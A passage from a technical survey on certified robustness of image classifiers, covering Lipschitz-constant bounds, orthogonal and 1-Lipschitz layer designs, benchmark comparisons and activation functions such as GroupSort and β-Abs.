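To see why, suppose a network's single output is the sum of n hidden units, where unit i computes ReLU(w_i · x). Wherever the network is differentiable, its gradient is the sum of the vectors w_i of the active units. If these vectors are linearly independent, every combination of active units occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and finding the one with the longest sum is a case of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

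Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. Luo and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis that the constant is inapproximable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory. These are worst-case results, so a method can still give good bounds for particular networks.

### Tighter bounds from the slope of the activation

The product bound assumes only that an activation never magnifies a change in its input. ReLU also never reverses the direction of that change. If a perturbation changes the input of unit i by Δy_i and its output by Δz_i, then Δz_i lies between 0 and Δy_i, so Δz_i · (Δy_i − Δz_i) is never negative.

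Mahyar Fazlyab and four co-authors used this condition in LipSDP, which they published in 2019. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for non-negative weights λ_i and the smallest ρ such that

‖Δout‖² + 2 · Σ λ_i · Δz_i · (Δy_i − Δz_i) ≤ ρ · ‖Δx‖²

for all possible values of Δx and Δz, where Δx is the change in the input and Δout the change in the output. The sum can't be negative, so the inequality implies ‖Δout‖ ≤ √ρ · ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. In the two-layer example, the weights 1/4 and 4 work with ρ = 1. The right side minus the left is then (Δx₁ − Δz₁/2)² + (Δx₂ − 2Δz₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore finds the true constant of 1.

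Finding the weights is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no positive eigenvalues. Luo and colleagues explain that the matrix for a deeper network has a row for every input and every hidden unit. For a CIFAR-10 network whose first layer has 64 channels at full resolution, the input and first layer alone need more than 68,000 rows. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, write that the program can be difficult to solve even for small networks. A later variant takes advantage of the matrix being mostly zeros, since each layer connects directly only to its neighbours, but they judge that it still doesn't scale to large problems. In 2024, Xu and Sivaranjani introduced ECLipsE, which replaces the single large program with a sequence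 of programs, each the size of one layer.

Fazlyab and colleagues' 2023 method, LipLT, gives up some of LipSDP's accuracy to avoid the semidefinite program. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU the split is ReLU(y) = y/2 + |y|/2, and the remainder |y|/2 has a constant of only 1/2. A network that computes W₁ · ReLU(W₀x) therefore has the bound

½ · ‖W₁W₀‖₂ + ½ · ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₀‖₂.

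This bound never exceeds the product bound, because ‖W₁W₀‖₂ is at most ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₀‖₂. In the two-layer example, W₁W₀ is the identity matrix, so the bound is ½ + 2 = 2.5 instead of 4. A refinement based partly on LipSDP lowers it to 1, but Fazlyab and colleagues used the simpler version in their experiments.

LipLT also accounts for cancellation inside a residual block. The block x − ReLU(x) equals x for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The residual formula adds the constants of the two terms and gives 1 + 1 = 2. LipLT writes ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2 and combines the linear parts, x − x/2 = x/2, before taking norms. The linear part and the remaining |x|/2 term each contribute ½, so the bound is 1.

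The number of norms to compute grows with the square of the number of layers, whereas the product needs only one norm per layer. Fazlyab and colleagues run many of these calculations in parallel on a GPU, so the time grows only in proportion to depth. If there are many classes, finding a separate constant for every pair still takes a lot of computation during training.

For Fazlyab and colleagues' MNIST network, the product method gave a bound of 2,760 on how much one class's lead over another can change per unit of distance. LipLT lowered this bound to 420, and pairwise constants lowered it to an average of 64. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the three figures were 2,057, 60 and 9.5. These improvements probably overstate what LipLT would achieve on an ordinary network, because Fazlyab and colleagues trained these networks to have large certified radii as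 computed with LipLT. The training therefore directly favored a lower LipLT bound but not a lower product bound.

### Bounds that hold near one input

A local bound can ignore combinations of active units that never occur near x. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, computes lower and upper limits on every unit's input within a ball around x. From these limits, some units are certain to stay active or inactive throughout the ball. Fast-Lip assumes the worst case for the remaining units, which could switch.

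For example, suppose that the lead of one class over another depends on a single number x and equals

2 · ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(x − 2).

For x above 2, all three units are active and the slope is 6. At x = 0 the lead is 2, so the global constant certifies a radius of 2/6, or 0.33. Within 2/3 of zero, however, the first unit stays active and the third stays inactive, so only the second can switch. The slope there is at most 3, which certifies a radius of 2/3. The true distance to the boundary is 1, since the lead falls to zero at x = −1.

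A local bound must be recalculated for each input, whereas a global constant applies to every input and radius. Hu, Zou and colleagues note that local bounds often take a lot of computation and may require activations with a bounded output during training. In deep networks, uncertainty about early units widens the limits on later ones, so fewer units are certain to stay active or inactive. Fazlyab and colleagues question whether local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over formal verifiers that also analyse a ball around one input and can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation.

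LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, computes the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network under the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. It uses integer variables to represent which ReLUs are active and passes the problem to a general-purpose solver. Because the problem is NP-hard, the method is practical only for small networks.

### Estimates from samples

CLEVER, another method by Weng and colleagues from 2018, estimates the local constant by sampling. It draws random points from a ball around x, computes the norm of the gradient of the lead at each one and records the largest values. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and takes that limit as its estimate.

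Sampling scales to large networks, and Luo and colleagues say that its estimates are often tight, but the estimates don't certify anything. Each sampled gradient gives a lower bound on the constant, and the fitted limit may be above or below the true value. If the estimate is too low, the resulting radius can extend past the decision boundary. For example, if the lead falls steeply only in a region that fills a millionth of the ball, a thousand random points would all miss it with 99.9% probability, but an adversary could search for it directly.

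The error can be large even for a small network with only two inputs. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, simulated annealing, a randomised search for the steepest point, found a slope of 5.77, while the grid search found 17.1. A radius based on 5.77 would be about three times as large as a slope of 17.1 allows.

### What an ordinary network can certify

Fazlyab and colleagues compare ordinary training with their own method on networks of essentially the same architecture. Their attack is projected gradient descent.

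| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | For large certified radii | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Ordinary | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | For large certified radii | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
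| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | For large certified radii | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

The attack reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 32.5%, so even a perfect verifier could certify no more than that, about half the other network's CRA. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ordinary network withstood the attack on 19.4% of images, slightly more than the other network's CRA of 18.0%. The Tiny-ImageNet figures therefore don't show how much of the gain in CRA comes from greater robustness and how much from making existing robustness provable.

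A tighter Lipschitz bound can substantially increase the certified radius of an ordinary network that is already fairly robust. For one small network of this kind, measured by Tsuzuku and colleagues, an exact global constant would have raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to about 0.5.

For large networks, the available bounds are too weak to show whether such robustness exists. With AlexNet's product bound of 36 million, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 0.0000002. Changing one pixel value by a single brightness step moves the image about 20,000 times as far. The greedy search's sixfold reduction in the bound would still leave the radius far below one step.

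Ordinary training does little to keep the Lipschitz constant small. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, falls as the margins on the training images grow, and scaling up the weights can enlarge those margins but also raises the Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues also summarise their earlier analysis of how the product bound changes during training, in which they found that the random noise from small batches contributes a term that can only increase the bound.

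## Building linear and convolutional layers with a known bound

A designer can build every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, instead of bounding the network's constant after training. The product of the layer bounds is then also 1, so the certified radius depends only on the margin. The network's true constant can still be far below 1, which makes the certified radii smaller than the true constant would allow, as a loose bound does for an ordinary network.

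### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

The simplest way to constrain a linear layer is to divide its matrix by its spectral norm. In the two-layer network from the previous section, which has matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) with a ReLU between them, this gives diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1) and lowers the product bound from 4 to 1. But each coordinate now shrinks to a quarter in one layer and passes through the other unchanged, so the true constant falls from 1 to 1/4. For five copies of the network in sequence, the division lowers the bound from 1,024 to 1 and the true constant from 1 to 1/1,024, so the bound is still 1,024 times too large. The margins shrink by the same factor as the bound, which leaves the certified radii unchanged.

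Gradients shrink too, because backpropagation multiplies them by the transposed weight matrices from the last layer back to the first. In this example, the gradient at the first layer is about a thousand times smaller than at the output.

An orthogonal matrix avoids both problems. It satisfies WᵀW = I, so ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖² for every x. The product bound is loose when successive layers stretch different directions most, but orthogonal layers preserve length in every direction, so a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product bound. The stack also preserves the length of gradients during backpropagation. ReLU would still shorten some signals, so designers usually combine orthogonal layers with activations that preserve length, such as MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values.

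### Constraining the layers through the loss

The constraint can enter through the loss, through the formula that produces the weights, or through the optimiser. In *Parseval Networks* (2017), Cissé, Bojanowski and colleagues used the loss. They added a penalty for each weight matrix W,

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1.

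Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with β and the learning rate both set to ½, is

W ← W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which is one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The step replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. If σ starts at 0.25, six steps give 0.37, 0.53, 0.72, 0.89, 0.98 and 0.9996. The algorithm converges if W has full rank and a spectral norm of at most 1 at the start.

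During training, the classification loss keeps moving W away from orthogonality, and running the algorithm to convergence after every update would take too much computation. With a smaller β or only a few steps, the singular values end up close to 1 but not exactly 1. If each of 50 layers had a spectral norm of 1.02, the product bound would be about 2.7. Anyone certifying such a network therefore has to measure the norms instead of assuming they equal 1. Cissé and colleagues found that networks trained with the penalty converged faster than ordinary ones, and that the extra step took negligible time for residual networks because their filters are small.

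### Computing constrained weights from free parameters

A parameterised layer stores an unconstrained matrix θ and computes its weights as W = Φ(θ). The function Φ returns a matrix with spectral norm at most 1 for any θ, so gradient descent can adjust θ freely. After training, W can usually be computed once and stored.

The table applies eight such functions to the same matrix θ, which has rows (2, 0) and (3, 2) and singular values 4 and 1. A is θ − θᵀ, which has rows (0, −3) and (3, 0).

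| Method | Formula for W | Rows of W in the example | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ / ‖θ‖₂ | (0.50, 0), (0.75, 0.50) | 1 and 0.25 |
| AOL | θD, where D divides column i by the square root of the sum of absolute entries in row i of θᵀθ | (0.46, 0), (0.69, 0.63) | 1 and 0.29 |
| Björck iteration | Start from θ / ‖θ‖₂ and repeat W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)) | (0.80, −0.60), (0.60, 0.80) | 1 and 1 |
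| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | (0.80, −0.60), (0.60, 0.80) | 1 and 1 |
| Cholesky | θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹, where L is lower triangular and LLᵀ = θᵀθ | (0.55, −0.83), (0.83, 0.55) | 1 and 1 |
| Exponential (SOC) | exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | (−0.99, −0.14), (0.14, −0.99) | 1 and 1 |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | (−0.80, 0.60), (−0.60, −0.80) | 1 and 1 |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, with V the first column of θ | (0.38, −0.92), (−0.92, −0.38) | 1 and 1 |

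Spectral normalisation and AOL (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022) only rescale θ. In the example, θᵀθ has rows (13, 6) and (6, 4), so AOL divides the columns of θ by √19 and √10. To see why the result never stretches a vector, let G = θᵀθ and let r_i be the sum of the absolute entries in its row i. For any v,

‖θDv‖² = Σ G_ij · (v_i/√r_i) · (v_j/√r_j) ≤ Σ |G_ij| · ½(v_i²/r_i + v_j²/r_j) = Σ v_i² = ‖v‖².

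The inequality uses ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2, and the next step uses the fact that the absolute values of the entries in row i sum to r_i. If the columns of θ are perpendicular, G is diagonal and AOL returns an exactly orthogonal matrix. Hu and colleagues report that AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

Björck iteration and LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) both return the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ. LOT computes the inverse square root with Newton's method. The Cholesky formula avoids the matrix square root and gives the same result as the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which keeps the direction of the first column and makes each later column perpendicular to the earlier ones.

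The exponential and the Cayley transform use only the skew-symmetric matrix A, for which Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. In the example, exp(A) rotates the plane by 3 radians, and the Cayley transform rotates it by about −143°. The diagonal of θ does not affect either one.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer, which uses the matrix W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of V. W reverses the part of a vector in that space and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. Since P is symmetric and P² = P, WᵀW = I − 4P + 4P² = I, so W is orthogonal. Computing W requires inverting only VᵀV, which is small when V has few columns. V must have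 fewer columns than rows, because if it were square and invertible, P would be the identity and W would always be −I.

A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions with a one-column V, for example, it can reflect but not rotate. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and rely on experiments in which networks of BRO layers performed about as well as networks of SOC or LOT layers.

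When a layer's input and output differ in size, the layer uses only the required number of rows or columns from a square orthogonal matrix. A widening layer still preserves all distances, while a narrowing layer discards part of the input and so can shrink distances but never increase them.

### Extending the constraint to convolutions

Making a convolution's small kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. For example, a filter that replaces each value in a signal with (current value + previous value)/√2 has a weight vector of norm 1, but it multiplies a constant signal by √2 and turns an alternating signal such as 1, −1, 1, −1 into zero.

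One solution is to work frequency by frequency. The discrete Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies and, with the right scaling, preserves distances. A convolution with circular padding, in which the left edge of the image continues at the right edge, acts on each frequency separately. It multiplies the channel values at each frequency by a complex matrix with one row and one column per channel. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has a spectral norm of at most 1. Cayley, LOT and BRO apply their formulas to each matrix, with the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose, and then transform the result back.

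A 32 × 32 grid with 64 channels has 1,024 such matrices with 4.2 million complex entries, which is more than a hundred times the number of weights in a 3 × 3 kernel. The constrained matrices generally correspond to a kernel as large as the image, so the layer must stay in the frequency domain and compute two Fourier transforms for every prediction. Circular padding also mixes opposite edges of the image. Lai and colleagues reduce this mixing by adding a border of zeros before the convolution and, except on ImageNet, removing it afterwards. Removing the border can lose some of the signal but can't increase the distance between two outputs, so the certificate remains valid.

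Other methods constrain the kernel itself. AOL applies its rescaling rule to the convolution's full matrix. This doesn't require constructing the matrix, because the entries of its Gram matrix (the equivalent of θᵀθ) are inner products of shifted copies of the kernel.

In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) use block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) to build an orthogonal kernel. A projection splits the channel values at each pixel into two perpendicular parts. Shifting one part by a pixel and adding it to the other preserves the total length, because the parts remain perpendicular. A k × k kernel combines k − 1 horizontal shifts of this kind, k − 1 vertical ones and one orthogonal matrix.

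The projection P keeps a whole number of dimensions, so gradual training can't change that number. The possible convolutions therefore fall into disconnected groups, and training stays in the group where it began. Li and colleagues proved that a single group can reproduce the convolutions in every group if it has twice as many channels and each projection keeps exactly half of the dimensions, so BCOP fixes the number at half.

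Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, credited BCOP with avoiding both the loose bounds and the excessive computation of earlier methods. Their own layer, SOC, applies the exponential series to a skew-symmetric kernel K:

x + K⋆x + (K⋆K⋆x)/2 + (K⋆K⋆K⋆x)/6 + …,

where ⋆ denotes convolution. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, describe the original version, which stops after 5 terms during training and 12 at prediction time. Lai and colleagues cite a warning that the truncated series may not be 1-Lipschitz. If K has a spectral norm of at most 1, as the method requires, the terms left out after five convolutions amount to at most 0.16% of the input's length. After 12, they amount to less than one part in 100 million, so the truncation matters little for the finished network.

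### Residual layers that are 1-Lipschitz

An ordinary residual block x + g(x) has a bound of 1 + Lip(g), which exceeds 1 unless g is constant. The weighted average αx + (1 − α)g(x), with α between 0 and 1, is 1-Lipschitz whenever g is. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, includes this block and another that applies g to half of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

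The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues achieves the bound without averaging by subtracting a carefully scaled term:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU or another activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1. For two inputs that differ by Δx, let Δy = WΔx be the difference before the activation and Δz the difference after it. With c = 2/‖W‖₂², the squared distance between the outputs is

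‖Δx − cWᵀΔz‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 2c · Δy·Δz + c² · ‖WᵀΔz‖².

The last term is at most c²‖W‖₂² · ‖Δz‖², which equals 2c · ‖Δz‖². The squared distance is therefore at most ‖Δx‖² − 2c · Δz·(Δy − Δz). The condition on the activation that LipSDP uses implies that Δz·(Δy − Δz) can't be negative, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

With a single unit, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, although the ordinary residual formula gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3.

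If power iteration underestimates the spectral norm, the proof no longer holds. In the one-unit example, an estimate of 0.9 would give a scale factor of 2.47 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.47 for the layer.

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which Araujo and four co-authors introduced in 2023, replaces power iteration with AOL's rescaling. It has the form

f(x) = x − 2WᵀTσ(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with a positive scale t_i for each hidden unit. To find T, the method chooses a positive diagonal matrix Q, applies AOL to WᵀQ⁻¹ to obtain D, and sets T = Q⁻²D². Training adjusts Q along with W. AOL guarantees that WᵀQ⁻¹D, which equals WᵀT^(1/2), has a spectral norm of at most 1. It follows that ‖WᵀTΔz‖² ≤ Σ t_i · Δz_i². Expanding the squared distance as before gives at most

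‖Δx‖² − 4 · Σ t_i · Δz_i · (Δy_i − Δz_i),

which again can't exceed ‖Δx‖². Both proofs also cover convolutions, with the transposed convolution in place of Wᵀ.

### Updating weights without leaving the orthogonal matrices

Parameterised layers have to evaluate Φ and differentiate through it at every training step. The optimiser can instead start from an orthogonal matrix X and make only updates that keep it orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step would not, because the sum of an orthogonal matrix and a gradient is generally not orthogonal. The update that Hu and colleagues use in LipNeXt works as follows:

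1. Compute the ordinary gradient ∇ of the loss with respect to X.
2. Form the skew-symmetric matrix S = ½(Xᵀ∇ − ∇ᵀX), which keeps the part of the gradient that turns X without stretching it.
3. Replace X with X · exp(−ηS), where η sets the step size.

The exponential is orthogonal because S is skew-symmetric, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. Hu and colleagues combine this update with the running averages of Adam, a standard optimiser.

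Computing an exact matrix exponential at each step would be slow, but large networks train with small learning rates, so the exponent A = −ηS is usually small and a short series is enough. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 when ‖A‖_F is below 0.05, adds one or two terms for larger norms below 1, and computes the full exponential when the norm is at least 1. The update adds at most five matrix multiplications. SOC benefits less from a short series because it exponentiates the entire kernel rather than a small change to it.

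The shortest series stretches vectors by a factor of at most √(1 + ‖A‖_F⁴/4). When ‖A‖_F is 0.05, the stretch is less than one part in a million per step, but the errors can accumulate. Hu and colleagues therefore replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch. They also adapt Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights halfway back towards an earlier version. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break orthogonality, so they return to the earlier matrix and apply half the accumulated update. Leaving out either technique lowered CRA on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points at a radius of 36/255.

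### Why LipNeXt uses shifts

The update works for matrices, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet found an equivalent that acts directly on a convolution's kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt avoids the problem by moving channel values between neighbouring pixels.

Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem about convolutions with one channel, circular padding and a stride of 1. Such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign.

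If a one-dimensional convolution preserves distances, its kernel can have only one nonzero entry, and that entry must be 1 or -1. This is because the kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had more than one nonzero entry, shifting a copy by the distance between the first and last of them would leave only one nonzero product in the overlap, the product of those two entries, so the kernel and its copy would not be perpendicular.

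This argument requires an image at least 2k − 1 pixels long for a kernel with k entries, because on a shorter image the copies also overlap around the other side. For example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves distances on a circle of three pixels. The published theorem omits this length requirement, and its proof uses only the sum of the entries and the sum of their squares, which are both 1 for this kernel too. This omission doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, because they only require that shifts preserve distances, and shifts always do.

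Shifts alone would not mix channels. A LipNeXt block therefore multiplies the channel values at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some channels by one pixel, and then multiplies by Rᵀ. One sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and the rest stay in place. The combined operation is an orthogonal convolution with several channels, closely related to BCOP's building blocks, but it requires only matrix multiplication and data movement. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix, a bias and an activation.

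Removing the shifts lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because this removed information about absolute positions. Adding a learned value for each position improved results, and with those values, circular padding worked better than zero padding.

### Comparing layers under equal conditions

Prach and colleagues compared seven types of layer in networks with the same convolutional architecture, activation, loss and optimiser. They trained models with about 1.5 to 100 million parameters on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger images. Each run had a budget of 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. Fixing the number of epochs instead would have given slower layers more computation. For each configuration, they tried 16 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay and chose the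 best on validation data.

The table gives the highest CRA that each layer reached at any model size in 24 hours, at a radius of 36/255.

| Layer | Work per prediction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Several convolutions | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | Two convolutions | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | Fourier transforms | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
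| SLL | Two convolutions | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | One convolution | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | One convolution | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

CPL took only slightly longer to train per epoch than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. AOL and SLL were nearly as fast as ordinary convolutions in small models but were slower in large ones. BCOP, Cayley and LOT took much longer. Cayley and LOT also needed memory that grows with the number of pixels, and the largest LOT model didn't fit on an 80 GB GPU. The medium-sized models usually did better than the largest ones, which completed fewer epochs in the same time.

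Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, SOC when computing resources are plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when prediction speed matters most. However, CPL was sensitive to weight initialisation, and some of its CIFAR-100 runs failed with numerical errors.

They suggest that layers with a built-in skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally perform better, although SLL scored below AOL, which has no skip connection, on three of the four datasets. They also found no sign of vanishing gradients in AOL, CPL and SLL, even though these layers can shrink signals. The near-orthogonality these layers reach during training may explain this. They didn't test plain spectral normalisation, so the result doesn't extend to it. Exact orthogonality prevents shrinkage, but it doesn't seem necessary for good results.

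### Lower computing costs and lower precision

Since that comparison, new designs have greatly reduced the computation that orthogonal layers need. BRO still uses Fourier transforms, but its narrow matrix V saves time and memory, and it needs no iterative approximation. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's Newton iteration can fail to produce an orthogonal layer, even with 64-bit numbers, when a common random initialisation replaces its identity initialisation.

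In another experiment, each type of layer was swapped into the same architecture, with as many layers as memory allowed, up to 12. Only 2 LOT layers or 6 Cayley layers fitted, but 12 BRO or 12 SOC layers did. The BRO network reached a CRA of 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and the SOC network reached 78.2%, so BRO's advantage over SOC is mainly in computation.

Boissin and colleagues reduced the computation that kernel-based methods require. Their adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) extends BCOP to strides, dilation and channel groups. It produces an ordinary kernel, and on ImageNet it took at most 1.13 times as long as an unconstrained convolution. The original SOC applied the exponential series to every input. Their version computes the exponential kernel once per weight update and stores it, so the computation for the series no longer depends on batch size.

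LipNeXt removes both the Fourier transforms and the parameterisation. Hu and colleagues measured training time on ImageNet with eight H100 GPUs. BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network of BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes per epoch, while a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes.

Part of LipNeXt's speed comes from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. BRONet's complex arithmetic can't take full advantage of such formats, and LiResNet, an earlier network that relies on power iteration, sometimes overflowed in bfloat16. But the format also makes a strict guarantee harder, because an orthogonal matrix rounded to bfloat16 is only approximately orthogonal. As Brau and colleagues note, the validity of LipNeXt's bound therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

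### Choosing a layer

| Main requirement | Suitable choice | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fast prediction with standard convolutions | AOC for exact orthogonality, AOL for a simpler formula | AOC needs a more complicated construction; AOL may shrink some signals |
| Good accuracy with limited memory and training time | CPL | Two convolutions per layer; needs a safe upper bound on the spectral norm |
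| A residual layer without power iteration | SLL | Two convolutions; weaker than CPL in the tests of Prach and colleagues |
| High accuracy on small images, with slower prediction acceptable | SOC | Several convolutions per layer, unless the program stores the exponential kernel |
| Many orthogonal layers based on Fourier transforms | BRO | Fourier transforms at prediction time; a single layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix |
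| A network with a billion or more parameters | LipNeXt | Requires its own architecture and optimiser; low precision complicates the guarantee |
| Minimal changes to an existing network | Parseval penalty | Only approximately orthogonal, so the norms have to be bounded separately |

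## Activations, attention and what a bounded network can represent

A stack of linear layers computes only a linear function, so everything else a 1-Lipschitz network can represent depends on the nonlinear operations between the layers.

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 away in ℓ2 distance from the nearest image of another class. A nearest-neighbour argument like the one Leino and colleagues used then shows that some 1-Lipschitz function classifies all of these images correctly with a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the usual 36/255. But networks of bounded layers may be unable to represent that function, or even much simpler ones.

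### The absolute value

The score |x| − 1 separates numbers near zero from numbers far from zero. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0, so the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary for every other x.

A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first layer is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1). Each has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. Dividing both by √2 makes the layers 1-Lipschitz, but the network then computes |x|/2, which halves the certified radius.

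No other weights do better with one hidden layer. Let w be the vector of input weights and v the vector of output weights, each with Euclidean norm at most 1. For large positive inputs, only units with positive input weights are active, and for large negative inputs, only those with negative input weights are. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the slope on each side is at most the norm of the active units' part of w times the norm of their part of v. The products for the two sides add up to at most 1, so the slopes can't both exceed 1/2 in size.

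More layers don't remove the problem. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, nondecreasing and applied to each unit separately. They proved that such a network is linear if it has a single output whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. With ReLU, this happens because backpropagation removes the part of the gradient that belongs to inactive units. The gradient can keep norm 1 only if every unit that affects the output stays active, which makes the network linear. Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict in training, where constrained ReLU networks kept most of their activations positive and so lost much of their ability to compute nonlinear functions.

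Huster and colleagues found a similar limit under the ℓ∞ norm. They add up the sizes of all the changes in the slope of a network's output along a line, plus the size of the slope at each end. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The total is at most 2k for a ReLU network with an ℓ∞ product bound of k, so the network needs k ≥ 2 to compute |x|. A zigzag with ten corners and slopes of ±1 has a total of 22 and needs k ≥ 11, although its true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

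They also extended the limit to the ℓ2 norm, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That is false in general, because the column (1, 1) has a spectral norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The theorem of Anil and colleagues is safer to use for ℓ2.

Both results depend on bounding each layer separately. When Huster and colleagues bounded the two layers of the |x| network jointly, they obtained the exact Lipschitz constant of 1.

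### Sorting and folding

Anil and colleagues proposed the GroupSort activation, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting reorders the values without deleting any, so the gradient keeps its norm. GroupSort is also 1-Lipschitz, because sorting two lists never increases the distance between them.

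MaxMin can compute |x| with 1-Lipschitz layers. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x|. ReLU would set one of the first layer's two values to zero, so even with output weights (1/√2, 1/√2) the network would return only |x|/2.

Sorting activations in larger groups doesn't add expressive power, because a network can sort a long list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, which requires only MaxMin and permutations. A full sort can also imitate MaxMin if large offsets keep each pair of values apart from the others. Anil and colleagues found that the full sort was often harder to train.

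MaxMin is also equivalent to the absolute value. Applied to a pair (a, b), it leaves the sum a + b unchanged and replaces the difference a − b with |a − b|. Rotating the pair by 45° makes the sum and difference separate coordinates, and neighbouring orthogonal layers can absorb the rotation. The absolute value folds the space along a plane, and the layers before and after it determine where the fold goes.

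LipNeXt uses this equivalence in its activation, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues proved that β-Abs with β = 0.5 has the same expressive power as MaxMin, and they compared several settings on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
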